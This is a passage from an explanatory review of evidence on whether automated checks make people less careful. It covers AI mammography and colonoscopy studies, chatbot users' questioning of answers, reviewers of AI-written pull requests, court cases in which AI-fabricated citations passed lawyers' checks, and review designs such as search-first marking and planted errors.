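The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial therefore can't show that AI reduced escaped errors, but it makes a large increase unlikely. The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant, but sensitivity also rises when screening finds cancers that would not have caused symptoms for years, or ever. The published percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared afterwards in the AI group. Most of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later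 screening or never.

MASAI is strong evidence that an organisation can cut human checking substantially without letting more errors through. It has less bearing on whether individuals become less careful, because the trial reduced the reading work by design. The published summary doesn't compare how carefully each radiologist examined scans with and without the software's marks.

A Spanish trial went further and removed human readers from most scans. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that the paper appeared in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026, and OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes the method. Elías-Cabot and colleagues put the scans of 31,301 women through two procedures. In one, two radiologists read every scan without AI. In the other, the software scored each scan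 from 1 to 10 and automatically passed those scoring 7 or less, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

| | Two radiologists, no AI | AI procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Scans with no human reader | none | 19,917 |
| Readings by radiologists | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers found by this procedure only | 24 | 54 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |

Of the 24 cancers that only the unaided radiologists found, 11 were on scans that nobody read in the AI procedure and 13 were on scans that radiologists read with the AI's support. On the scans read with that support, the AI procedure found 54 cancers that the unaided radiologists missed, a net gain of 41. Including the 11 cancers on unread scans reduces the net gain to 30.

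In the break-even formula, the human detection rate on the automatically passed scans was zero. The whole procedure still found more cancers, which was possible because only 11 of the 252 known cancers were in that group. Recalls rose by about 15%, well over the 5% limit the researchers had set, so roughly seven more women came back for tests for each extra cancer found. Nine of the 11 cancers were on tomosynthesis scans, a newer, three-dimensional kind of mammogram. On those scans, the AI procedure found about as many cancers overall as the unaided radiologists. The trial can't count cancers that both procedures missed. Every woman went through both, so cancers diagnosed later, between screenings, couldn't be attributed to either one.

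These results don't extend to every label that reads "normal" or "verified". The screening software had learned from very large collections of scans with known outcomes, and its makers could set its thresholds to pass only the safest cases. Onweller and colleagues found that citations in AI research reports often fail to support the claims. A label based only on the presence of citations would therefore miss far more errors than the Spanish software did, and readers would have much less reason to relax their own checks.

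### When doctors work without the AI again

A study of colonoscopies suggests that AI can also affect how people work when they aren't using it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

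Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres installed software that marks possible growths on the live video, and then used it on some days but not others. In the three months before installation, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations (226 of 795). In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of the examinations they did without the software (145 of 648). The difference remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

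Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. Johan Hulleman, a researcher at Manchester University, told Michigan Public (2025) that three months seemed very short for losing a skill that had taken 26 years to build. His objection is stronger against a loss of skill than a loss of attention, since habits can change within weeks.

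The number of examinations also rose, from 795 before the software to 1,382 afterwards, including those with AI. Poland had suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. Doctors may have worked faster, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study didn't report how long doctors spent examining the bowel as they withdrew the camera. That time would have measured scrutiny directly and helped to separate the effects of hurry from those of dependence on the software.

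Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations they did with AI, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. In a randomised trial, the same software had raised detection by about a fifth. If it had the same effect here, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 21% of these patients without it, close to the 22.4% they reached on days when it was off. Detection therefore seems to have fallen both with and without the software. This fits better with a change in the patients, more hurried work or a general loss of care than with the idea that doctors relaxed only when they lacked the software's help.

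The fall was clearest in the share of examinations in which the doctor found any adenoma. The number of advanced adenomas per examination stayed the same, and doctors found six cancers before the software was introduced and eight afterwards, but both are so rare that a moderate change could have been missed. Detection rates fell most at centres where they had been high to begin with. This would fit the prediction that careful people have more care to lose, but rates that are unusually high in one period also tend to drop in the next by chance.

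The trials that established the software's value compared doctors using AI with doctors working without it. If regular use had already lowered the doctors' unaided performance, those trials would make the software look better than it is. Zhou considers this idea hard to support without knowing whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had already used AI. A three-month test at Zhou's own hospital found no benefit from such software. The detection rate was 40.1% with it and 41.8% without it.

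A Japanese study found no decline. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors for three years at a hospital with detection software in half of its examination rooms. They compared 2,356 patients examined with the software to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. In the rooms without software, doctors who had started with high detection rates improved, and those who had started with low rates stayed about the same. Three years is a better test of lasting change than three months. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* welcomed the result but noted that the study covered a single hospital and that the team included developers of the software.

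In the same data, doctors found significantly more large adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers in the rooms without software, according to *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the study. The letter suggests that the software distracts doctors by drawing attention to tiny growths that matter little. Developers who started from an AI code review likewise added mostly minor comments. The letter argues that the differences between the rooms are too consistent to be chance, but they could still come from differences between the patients. Okumura and colleagues didn't assign patients at random, and those with more worrying symptoms may have ended up in the rooms without software.

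The colonoscopy evidence is therefore mixed, and neither study recorded how carefully doctors looked. Together, the studies are a reason to track serious errors separately, since a check that helps people find more small problems can improve the usual quality score while people still miss the important ones.

### What chatbot users ask about

Chatbot answers get no follow-up test comparable to a biopsy, so conversation logs don't show how many errors users missed. They do show how people respond to answers in ordinary use rather than in tasks set by a researcher. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 pairs of an AI answer and the user's next message. The pairs came from 98,007 conversations that people had shared publicly or agreed to contribute to research. In 368,644 pairs, the answer contained something a person could check and the user replied to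 it.

A language model sorted these replies into three groups. *Checking* meant asking for evidence or confirmation, as in "What is your source?" *Challenging* meant disputing the answer or offering a correction. All other replies that continued from the answer counted as *accepting*. People checked or challenged in 28.7% of cases.

A word search found appeals to research, reports, experts or another authority in 31.9% of the answers, but only 1.33% contained an explicit web address. The matching answers were hardly more likely than the others to include a link. The search was crude, and a small audit suggested that about a third of the matches were mistaken. After that correction, appeals to authority were still about 16 times as common as links.

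The second figure probably understates how many links people saw. Perplexity is a search product that normally displays its sources, yet only 0.5% of its answers in these records contained a web address. When a Perplexity answer seemed to cite something, the record had no source for it 40% of the time. Some links must have disappeared when people shared or exported their conversations. Even so, many answers in the logs sounded sourced but had no link their readers could have clicked to check them.

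Biswas and Lin found that people checked and challenged AI answers more when the answers appealed to authority, included links or suggested verification, after adjusting for the topic, the length of the answer and the AI system. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the appearance of sources reassured people.

| Feature of the answer | Checking, relative to accepting | Challenging, relative to accepting |
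|---|---|---|
| Web address | 1.73 times | 1.86 times |
| Suggestion to verify | 1.23 times | 1.24 times |
| Uncertain wording | 1.10 times | 1.04 times |

In the first row, the ratio of checking replies to accepting ones was 1.73 times as high for answers with a web address as for answers without one. Because so few answers had a web address, the adjustment for the AI system was coarser in this row than in the others.

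This doesn't prove that links make people more careful. Models may add links mostly when a question concerns disputed or recent facts, where people are likely to ask for evidence anyway. Someone who has asked for sources once may also get links in every later answer and keep asking. The result is evidence against a strong reassuring effect, but these differences could hide a moderate one.

The logs also don't record clicks or searches elsewhere, so they leave out the kind of scrutiny that citations should encourage most. A user who opens a link, confirms the claim and moves on counts as accepting it, as does a user who believes everything. People who left without replying don't appear at all. The 28.7% includes mistaken objections, since nobody checked whether the user or the AI was right.

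How often users questioned answers varied widely between conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users checked or challenged answers in more than 70% of their replies. Such conversations were more common when people had come for technical help (14%) or information (12%) than for help with writing (5%). In technical work, people often find out quickly when an answer is wrong, because the program doesn't run.

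Questioning one answer made people only slightly more likely to question the next. A challenge was 24.6 percentage points more likely after another challenge than after an accepted answer, but when Biswas and Lin shuffled the order of replies within each conversation, 18.3 points of that gap remained. The gap therefore came mainly from differences between conversations, such as the user, the task or the quality of the answers. In the laboratory, people stayed alert after a first checker that visibly made mistakes. The logs contain only a faint sign of the same effect from one answer to the next, though it isn't possible to tell from them when a user had correctly spotted an error.

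### Reviewers of AI-written code

Software projects are well suited to studying layered checks because most changes pass through automated tests before a colleague approves them. AI agents now write many of these proposed changes, which are called pull requests. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 code reviewers from 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. Each answered the same questions about changes written by people and changes written mainly by AI.

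| | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high trust before reviewing | 53% | 16% |
| Usually approve once tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Usually approve once they have reasoned through the critical cases themselves | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Run or inspect the tests when checking difficult logic | 52% | 65% |
| Block approval if they run out of time to verify part of the change | 19% | 44% |

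For AI-written code, reviewers say they look at the tests more often but are less willing to rely on them alone. Only 15.0% said they trust AI output on difficult logic if the tests pass. This caution is sensible when the same agent may have written the tests. In written answers, 25 people mentioned weak or misleading evidence, including shallow tests and overconfident explanations, as a reason AI-written changes are harder to approve.

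These reviewers seem to treat a passed test as a reason to examine the test, which is the opposite of automation bias. But nearly a quarter of the survey's respondents named test coverage as what usually convinces them to approve an AI-written change. The reviewers were also describing their own habits, and people who answer a survey about AI code review may be unusually interested in doing it well. The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' experiment set out to test the AI's answers too, but did no better than the AI.

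Records of what reviewers do are less consistent. Rahman and colleagues summarise studies of public code repositories in which many pull requests from AI agents received no human review. The people involved often guided the agent rather than inspecting its code independently. Another study, of 278,790 review conversations, found that human reviewers went through more rounds of review with AI-written code than with human-written code. Both findings can be true if people approve routine changes without review and discuss the rest at length. The extra rounds may also reflect more faults in the code rather than closer review.

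An experiment by Singh and colleagues, which Rahman and colleagues describe, raises further doubt about whether stated distrust changes decisions. The researchers asked 385 developers whether to accept a proposed revision, and told some that a person had written it and others that an AI had. The label had no detectable effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. In a laboratory study of 28 people by Tang and colleagues, those who knew that code came from a language model put more effort into some kinds of checking.

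None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the automated tests. Human-written code usually passes tests too, so a difference between the survey's two columns reflects how people regard the author as well as how much they rely on the tests. A more direct study would compare projects before and after they adopted tests or a review bot, measuring the time reviewers spent on each change and the number of faults found later, adjusted for the amount of code submitted.

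The last adjustment matters because AI changes the volume of work as well as its quality. Among the 158 survey respondents who explained why AI-written changes are harder to approve, 42 mentioned the size or number of the changes. One wrote that the sheer volume makes it easy to become overwhelmed. Overwhelmed reviewers may check each change less carefully even if they trust neither the AI nor its tests.

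## Court filings, reports and papers whose errors passed the checks

The most detailed records of failed checks come from lawsuits, because a judge who discovers an invented case in a brief (a written legal argument) can order the lawyers to explain under oath how it got there. Consulting firms and journals seldom have to give such an account, and surveys and review logs rarely show how a particular error got through.

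Lawyers already have a procedure for catching these errors. In a citation check, or cite check, someone confirms that each cited case exists, contains the quoted words and supports the point being made.

### A check that everyone assumed and nobody made

In *Lacey v. State Farm* (C.D. Cal., 2025), an insurance dispute in federal court, two law firms filed a ten-page brief with 27 legal citations. About nine were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist. The special master, a retired judge the court had appointed to handle part of the lawsuit, ordered the lawyers to explain. Their sworn statements describe what each lawyer checked and what they thought others had done.

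| Step | What the person checked | What the person believed |
|---|---|---|
| A partner at the first firm wrote an outline using three AI tools | None of the citations | The notes accurately reflected current law |
| An associate at the second firm wrote the brief from the outline | Only the cases he had found himself | The outline's cases were "already cite checked" |
| A partner at the second firm commented on the draft | The request and the factual examples | A cite check would take place before filing |
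| The first firm finalised and filed the brief | Mainly the formatting | Someone had done the cite check |

In the same brief and the same week, the associate verified the cases he had found in Westlaw, a legal database, but not those he had received from a respected colleague. This allows only a rough comparison, because looking for a case in a database already involves reading some of it. Still, he said he relied on the outline because he believed an earlier check had been done. That check never took place, so it removed no errors, and his reduced scrutiny could only leave more of them uncaught.

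However, the lawyers at the second firm were trusting a colleague rather than a machine. They did not know that the outline's author had used AI, and their own firm blocked access to legal AI tools for staff without training. The case is therefore poor evidence of automation bias, but it does show how easily people assume that a professional-looking document has had the usual checks. Readers of a polished AI report with citations could make the same assumption.

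The special master found the first errors when he tried to read two of the cited cases. On the day of filing, he told the lawyers that he could not find one case and that the other did not contain a long quotation attributed to it. Two hours later they submitted a new version that replaced both passages, but one replacement had the wrong page number. About half a dozen other AI errors remained, apparently including a second case that did not exist.

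The partner at the second firm later said it was obvious by then that any cite check had had problems, but he was confident that they were limited to the two passages. The special master had named two errors, and the lawyers seem to have treated the rest of the brief as sound. This resembles what happened when software marked some cancers on a mammogram and missed others. The remaining errors were not hard to find, since the lawyers produced a list within three days when the special master ordered a review of every citation.

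The special master wrote that the invented authorities had persuaded him, or at least intrigued him, and had almost ended up in a judicial order. In a Georgia divorce case, a trial court did issue an order that relied on nonexistent cases, and an appeals court vacated it. The appeals court's ruling is reprinted in APTA's *Current AI ethics opinions and other authorities* (2025), a collection from a public-transport association.

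### Machine checks that let the errors through

The same collection reprints *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a 2025 appeal in an employment dispute. The employee's lawyer drafted two briefs, used ChatGPT to "enhance" them, and had other AI systems check the results for errors. He then filed the briefs without reading the enhanced versions. In the opening brief, 21 of the 23 quotations from cases were fabricated.

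Mixon, the managing attorney of the appeals court that decided the case, identifies the checkers as Claude, Gemini and Grok in *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction* and writes that the systems "amplified each other's fabrications". The court's findings do not confirm this, because they establish that the lawyer used AI to check for errors but not what he asked for or what the systems replied. Without access to the cases, a chatbot might have corrected only the wording. It might also have raised doubts that the lawyer ignored.

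Whatever the reason, the three checks did badly. If each had independently caught 70% of the invented quotations, the rate in Han's calculation, and the lawyer had removed everything they flagged, ChatGPT would have had to invent nearly 800 for 21 to remain.

The opposing lawyers did not catch the errors either. They answered the brief on its merits and apparently learned of the fabrications only when the judges asked about them. The California Court of Appeal published its decision as a warning to other lawyers. It fined the employee's lawyer $10,000 but awarded nothing to the opposing lawyers, partly because they had not alerted the court.

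According to Gizmodo's *Attorney hit with historic fine for citing AI generated cases*, a lawyer in an Oregon case filed a brief with 15 invented citations and nine invented quotations. He told the court that his staff had asked Google whether the cases were real and had been told that they were. If so, the staff suspected that something might be wrong but stopped checking after getting that answer, much as an explicit all-clear seemed to reassure people in the mammogram experiments.

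The most elaborate series of machine checks was in a New York trademark lawsuit. In June 2025, a defendant's lawyer filed a brief that cited 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. According to Judge Katherine Polk Failla's *Opinion and Order*, he said under oath that he first ran some of the arguments through vLex, a legal research service with AI features. He then used another service, Paxton AI, as a cite checker, and finally ran the brief "through AI to check again". He did not cite-check the brief himself.

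Two days after he filed, a lawyer for another defendant sent him a list of the errors. He replied that his tools "do not verify Westlaw citations and did not flag the inaccuracies". By his own account, then, the lack of a warning was little evidence that those citations were correct. He had nevertheless accepted the citation formats the tools suggested or assumed that the references matched cases in his files.

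At a hearing, the lawyer gave a different explanation. He said the automated cite check had introduced the errors and he had mistaken them for corrections. Failla rejected this as incoherent and concluded that the lawyer had used AI to generate the false citations and never verified them. On the judge's version of events, the cite check failed to remove at least 14 errors.

His later filings also contained errors, even after the judge had begun scrutinising his citations. For one, he used another AI tool, NotebookLM, to confirm that he had referred to his material correctly, but the filing attributed a quotation to a well-known court decision when the words came from an article about it. For the next, he said he had put the cases into a spreadsheet and downloaded each one, checking the citations but not the substance. One citation still led to a case that did not exist. Ars Technica's *Lawyer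 sets new standard for abuse of AI; judge tosses case* (2026) reported that Failla ended the case in February 2026 with a default judgment against his client.

### People who opened the source and missed the error

In *Concord Music v. Anthropic*, music publishers sued Anthropic over song lyrics. Anthropic's lawyers, from Latham & Watkins, submitted a declaration by one of the company's data scientists on how large a sample of records to examine. One footnote cited an article with a made-up title and the wrong authors, and people who had the right document in front of them missed the error.

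One of the lawyers described what had happened in a sworn statement, Dukanovic (2025), in *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365*.

1. A lawyer found a real statistics article through Google, as possible support for the data scientist's view.
2. Dukanovic gave Claude the link and asked for a properly formatted citation. Claude returned the right journal, year and link, but the wrong title and authors.
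3. The data scientist read the article itself.
4. The team that checked the citations opened the link, confirmed that the article supported the declaration, and corrected the volume and page numbers. They did not notice that the title and authors were wrong.

The article was "Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events", by McGrath and Burke. The footnote called it "A Statistician's Guide to Making Sound Inferences from Noisy Data" and credited Dutant and Staffel, according to the text reproduced in *Anthropic's attorney from Latham* (2025), a post on the legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. The same formatting introduced smaller mistakes in two other citations, which the checkers also missed. One of these mistakes was an extra word in a company's name.

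If care were measured by counting opened sources, these checkers would have seemed careful. They had corrected other parts of the same citation, so they had some reason to doubt the rest. As with the circuit boards, people looked where the error was and didn't see it. Dukanovic doesn't explain why they missed it, but they may have assumed that a tool given the link would copy the title correctly.

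A lawyer for the publishers raised the error in the footnote, Fortune (2025) reported. The mistake was small, since the link led to the right article. But the judge struck the paragraph that relied on the footnote and found that the error undermined the credibility of the whole declaration, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge van Keulen strikes part of Anthropic's Olivia Chen's declaration* (2025).

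In a lawsuit over mass layoffs by the Trump administration, a lawyer used AI to draft a brief that contained some invented quotations. In a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers Apologize for Fake AI Quotes in Trump Mass Layoffs Case*, he said he had reviewed the cited cases "generally to confirm their applicability" but had not checked the quotations. Both he and the Latham team, which had confirmed the substance of a source but missed the error in its title, could truthfully have said that someone had reviewed the sources.

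Errors can also get past a formal review procedure. In April 2026 the Wall Street firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised for an emergency motion in a bankruptcy case, as Bloomberg Law's *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for AI Hallucination* (2026) reported. The motion had misquoted the Bankruptcy Code and cited a case that did not exist, according to Legal Cheek. The firm's letter, quoted in Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*, acknowledged that staff had not followed its rules on AI and that its separate review of citations had not caught the errors. The opposing firm found them. We can't tell from either failure whether the reviewers checked less carefully because they thought an earlier step had dealt with the problem.

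Someone who checks every citation in an AI-generated brief can still miss an argument or a decisive case that the model left out. *Cite Checking to Find Hallucinated Cases Deemed Insufficient* (Berman, 2026) quotes a court's view that generating a brief with AI and then merely cite-checking it "bears no resemblance to the competent practice of law".

### Whether anyone would have looked without the check

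Whether a check did harm in these cases depends on what the lawyers would have done without it, or without assuming that someone else had made it. Some failures can be explained without supposing that a check made anyone less careful. In *Lexos Media v. Overstock*, a 2026 case in Kansas, FindLaw reports that nobody had checked the AI's citations, and a judge ruled that five lawyers had broken the rule requiring a reasonable inquiry before filing.

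| Case | Check before filing | What it could have caught | Would someone have looked without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lacey* | None, though several lawyers assumed one | Nothing | Probably |
| Oregon brief | Asking Google whether the cases were real | Uncertain | Probably |
| *Noland* | Other AI systems | Uncertain | Unclear |
| New York trademark case | Three rounds of AI review | Not the Westlaw citations, according to the lawyer | Probably not |
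| *Concord* | A manual citation check | All of the errors | People did look |
| *Lexos* | None | Nothing | Nobody did |

The Oregon brief is the most likely example of an automated check replacing human scrutiny. The staff wanted to know whether the cases were real, and they might well have looked them up in a legal database if they hadn't had Google's answer. But this account comes from a lawyer who was explaining a serious failure and reportedly blamed a paralegal.

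In *Noland*, running the briefs through other AI systems may have persuaded the lawyer that he didn't need to read them again. But he also told the court that he had not known AI could invent legal authorities. If so, he had little reason to check, and might have filed ChatGPT's version unread even without using the other systems.

The New York lawyer probably wouldn't have checked his brief properly even without the AI. He said that when he had more time, he went to a bar association library and used the legal databases Westlaw or Lexis, but for this brief he "didn't have the time". If that is true, he skipped the human check because of the deadline and relied on the rounds of AI review instead. His later errors, made after explicit warnings, suggest that he was generally unwilling to read the cases.

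Deadlines may partly explain the other failures too. The partner who wrote the outline in *Lacey* was preparing for a trial due to start on the day the brief was filed, and he blamed haste for the missing cite check. Sullivan & Cromwell's filing was an emergency motion. A lawyer short of time is more likely both to use AI and to skip human review, so the two will often occur together even if neither causes the other.

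Nothing in *Concord* suggests that an earlier check made people less careful. Claude was asked to format the citation, not to verify it, and several people then examined the source. The harm came from an error the automated step added, which a lawyer copying the title from the article by hand would probably have avoided.

One of the six cases in the table is a fairly good example of people scrutinizing work less because it had passed an automated check, and another might be. In *Lacey*, trust in a colleague had a similar effect.

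### The successes that leave no record

The number of known failures is growing. A database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin lists more than 1,600 cases worldwide, including more than 1,100 in the United States, in which courts have flagged material invented by AI, according to *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe. But the database can't be used to tell whether automated checks make such failures more common, because it leaves out the filings in which a check worked.

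Suppose 10,000 briefs each contain one invented citation, and lawyers without an automated checker catch 70% of them. Courts receive 3,000 faulty briefs. Suppose another 10,000 such briefs first go through a checker that removes 90% of the invented citations, and the lawyers, reassured, catch only half of the rest. Courts then receive 500 faulty briefs. Someone who read only the court orders about those 500 would see that every one had passed the checker and that a lawyer had still missed the error, but would not see the 9,000 invented citations that the checker removed.

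The same selection affects who seems to find errors. A special master, a panel of judges or another party's lawyers found the errors in *Lacey*, *Noland*, *Concord* and the New York case. A firm's own reviewers may often find errors too, but they correct them before filing, so no judge writes an order about them.

Court records also over-represent errors that are easy to prove. Anyone with a legal database can confirm that a case doesn't exist. It takes more work to show that a brief misrepresents a real decision, and an omission may never come to light. The other side in a lawsuit has a strong motive to look for mistakes, although in *Noland* that was not enough. A consulting report or a company's internal memo usually has no such opponent, so a smaller share of its errors may be found.

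Explanations given after the event also need caution, because a lawyer facing punishment has good reason to say "I thought someone had checked it" rather than "I didn't bother". The special master in *Lacey* accepted the lawyers' accounts, while Failla rejected most of what she heard. In the music case, the publishers objected that Dukanovic's statement was hearsay about how the data scientist had prepared her evidence. Concord Music (2025) also pointed out that the real article mentions error margins from 10% to 50%, not the 25% that the data scientist proposed, though Dukanovic had argued that 25% was consistent with that range. The judge seemed sceptical that a manual check had missed the wrong title and authors.

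Messages written at the time are better evidence, but they can also mislead. When the lawyers in *Lacey* sent their corrected brief, the associate wrote that the two faulty references had been "inadvertently included" and that the lawyers had since updated them. It emerged only in the sworn statements, four days later, that the citations had come from an AI-assisted outline that nobody had checked.

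## Trials of review procedures that keep people checking

Sullivan & Cromwell filed a faulty motion despite having rules on using AI and a separate review of citations. An organisation can also change the review task, for instance by hiding a check's result until the reviewer has formed an opinion, or by planting errors to see whether anyone finds them. Some experiments support such changes. Cymek found no loafing when review was blinded, people who expected individual feedback kept checking, and reviewers who saw passages from the source caught more errors than those who saw a model's explanation. Researchers have tested several other procedures, most of which take more of the reviewer's time.

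### Searching before seeing the computer's marks

Software that marks suspicious areas on a scan can show its marks immediately or only after the reader has searched alone. The psychologist Melina Kunar compared the two arrangements in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*. Twenty people recruited at a university each judged 1,000 mammograms per arrangement, of which 100 contained a cancer. The software marked 60 of those cancers correctly, marked the wrong place for 20 and marked nothing for the other 20. In the search-first arrangement, people gave an answer, saw the image again with any marks, and then confirmed or changed their answer.

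| | Marks shown at once | Search first, then marks |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed overall | 29% | 21% |
| Cancers missed when the mark was correct | 6% | 11% |

False alarms did not differ significantly. The second look took about half a second on average, after 1.3 seconds for the first. Radiologists take far longer over real scans, so these times are a poor guide to how long a second look would take in a clinic.

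Searching first helped mainly when the software put its mark in the wrong place. When the software marked nothing, the two arrangements did not differ significantly. It is therefore unclear whether the procedure would help an analyst whose report arrives with no warnings, where the greater danger is that the software missed an error.

People who searched first also missed more of the correctly marked cancers, perhaps because they had already settled on an answer and discounted a mark that contradicted it. On Kunar's figures, this loss outweighs the gain from searching first once the software correctly marks more than about 74% to 85% of cancers. The threshold is 74% if the overall miss rates give equal weight to each kind of cancer, and 85% if they give equal weight to each image. Both figures assume that the remaining cancers are split evenly between wrong marks and no marks.

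In a separate experiment, Kunar let people search each image and then choose whether to see the marks. They asked for the marks on only 34% of images. They missed more cancers than when the marks appeared at once (32% compared with 26%), but raised fewer false alarms (17% compared with 30%). A critique that reviewers have to request might similarly go unread most of the time.

Delaying the marks could also make the first search less careful, because the reader knows that help is coming. *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?* (Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 52 non-experts, who searched 100 artificial images for small clusters. They searched both with no marks and with marks that appeared after their first search. Eye tracking showed that people covered significantly less of the image when they expected marks, but they were not significantly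 worse at finding the targets that the software left unmarked.

Kunar argued that fewer misses in the search-first arrangement were evidence against this safety-net effect. But the two results are compatible, because Kunar compared late marks with immediate ones, whereas Du-Crow and colleagues compared late marks with none. A reader who expects marks may search less thoroughly than one working without them, and still be misled less often than one who sees the marks from the start. Kunar's experiments included no unaided group, so they can't show whether expecting marks made the first search less thorough.

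The safety-net effect can also make the software look more useful in a trial than it is. This happens if the trial uses the reader's first answer to measure unaided performance, but the reader was relying on the marks the software would show later. Du-Crow and colleagues recommend that trials allow for this.

Looking at less of an image doesn't always make radiologists less accurate. In an eye-tracking study described by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), radiologists with AI support looked at less of the breast and concentrated on suspicious areas, and their accuracy improved modestly. The test set contained many more cancers than ordinary screening does, so the result may not carry over to the clinic. The same team is now testing whether AI support should appear immediately or only on request, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. In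 the German screening programme, alerts already appear only after the radiologist has searched the image.

### Planted errors

Airport screeners face an extreme version of the rare-error problem, because almost no bags contain a weapon. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues explain in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* that these fakes appear in 1–4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it was a fake. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without the fake image. The fakes make targets more common and let airports measure how many each screener catches.

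Buser and colleagues tested whether airport screeners' scores on fakes predict how well they catch real prohibited items. At one European airport, 728 screeners saw 1.2 million fakes over four years. The study compared their scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items past them. A screener whose score was one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of catching the real item. But screeners caught only 79% of the real items, a smaller share than of the fakes. The scores therefore help to rank screeners and track changes over time, but they overstate how many real threats screeners would find.

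Scoring individuals requires many fakes. On average, a screener had to see about 125 fakes in half a year for 70% of the variation in scores to reflect real differences between screeners. That is enough for comparing groups, but Buser and colleagues recommend at least 80% for decisions about individuals, which required about 214 fakes. An analyst who reviews 20 AI reports a week, with planted errors in 3% of them, would see only about 16 in half a year, which is too few to judge that analyst fairly, though the organisation could still measure a whole team.

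The fakes also have to look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 professional screeners rated 600 of these images. They judged that 34% contained a visible flaw, such as a gun that seemed to pass through a shoe, or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for fakes added to loose items in a tray and 8% for fakes added to a bag. Screeners who learn to spot such flaws could score well without getting better at finding weapons. Reviewers of AI reports could likewise learn to recognize the style of whoever plants the errors.

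There is less evidence that planting errors helps people detect real ones. *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* (Hopkin) describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which airport screeners searched several sets of images, only one of which contained many banned objects. The screeners detected banned objects better in that set, and the improvement carried over when the objects became rare again. This fits the earlier result on bursts of frequent targets.

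Other results are less encouraging. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. This is a demanding comparison, since a second reader costs much more than a few planted cases. *When experience does not promote expertise*, on people who check identity documents, advises against using feedback to reduce misses of rare fakes. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, and that one of them, adding common targets, did not help people find rare ones. Planting misspelt names may therefore not help reviewers find invented papers.

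A rough calculation suggests that planting 40 errors in 1,000 reports might help a reviewer catch one more real error. Suppose a check leaves errors in 10 of the reports. People in the 2005 experiment missed 30% of targets that were this rare, so the reviewer would miss three. Planting errors in 40 of the clean reports raises the share with an error from 1% to 5%. Interpolating between the experiment's results suggests that the reviewer would then miss about 20%, or two real errors. The organisation would also have to make sure that no planted errors stayed in the reports.

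Planting errors is easier to justify as a way to measure how many errors reviewers catch. Suppose an organisation plants 50 errors and its reviewers catch 40. The estimated detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval (Wilson's formula) of 67% to 89%. Suppose also that reviewers working without the check would catch 80% of errors, and the check removes 20%. The check then does harm if reviewers using it catch less than 75% of the errors it leaves. Because 75% is inside the interval, 50 planted errors are too few to tell whether the check does harm. Reducing the uncertainty to 5 percentage points either way would take about 250 planted errors.

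The same result gives an estimate of how many real errors the reviewers missed. If they also found 16 real errors in the same documents, a detection rate of 80% implies that there were about 20 and that they missed about 4. The ends of the interval give a range of 2 to 8 missed errors.

Measuring the detection rate without planting defects would require far more documents. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives the example of 1,000 items containing 20 defects. A random sample of 100 items would contain about two defects, so missing one would change the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points.

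All of these estimates assume that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. The real errors that reach reviewers are the ones the automated check missed, so an organisation should run its planted errors through the same check and use only those it also misses. Otherwise it may measure how well people find errors that would never have reached them.

In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, the consultant Leigh Coney suggests occasionally inserting errors into AI output, recording whether reviewers catch them and sharing the results anonymously with the team. Like Yin and colleagues' payment scheme, this is only a proposal, so the best evidence on planting errors still comes from people checking X-ray images.

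### Making people do more before they accept an answer

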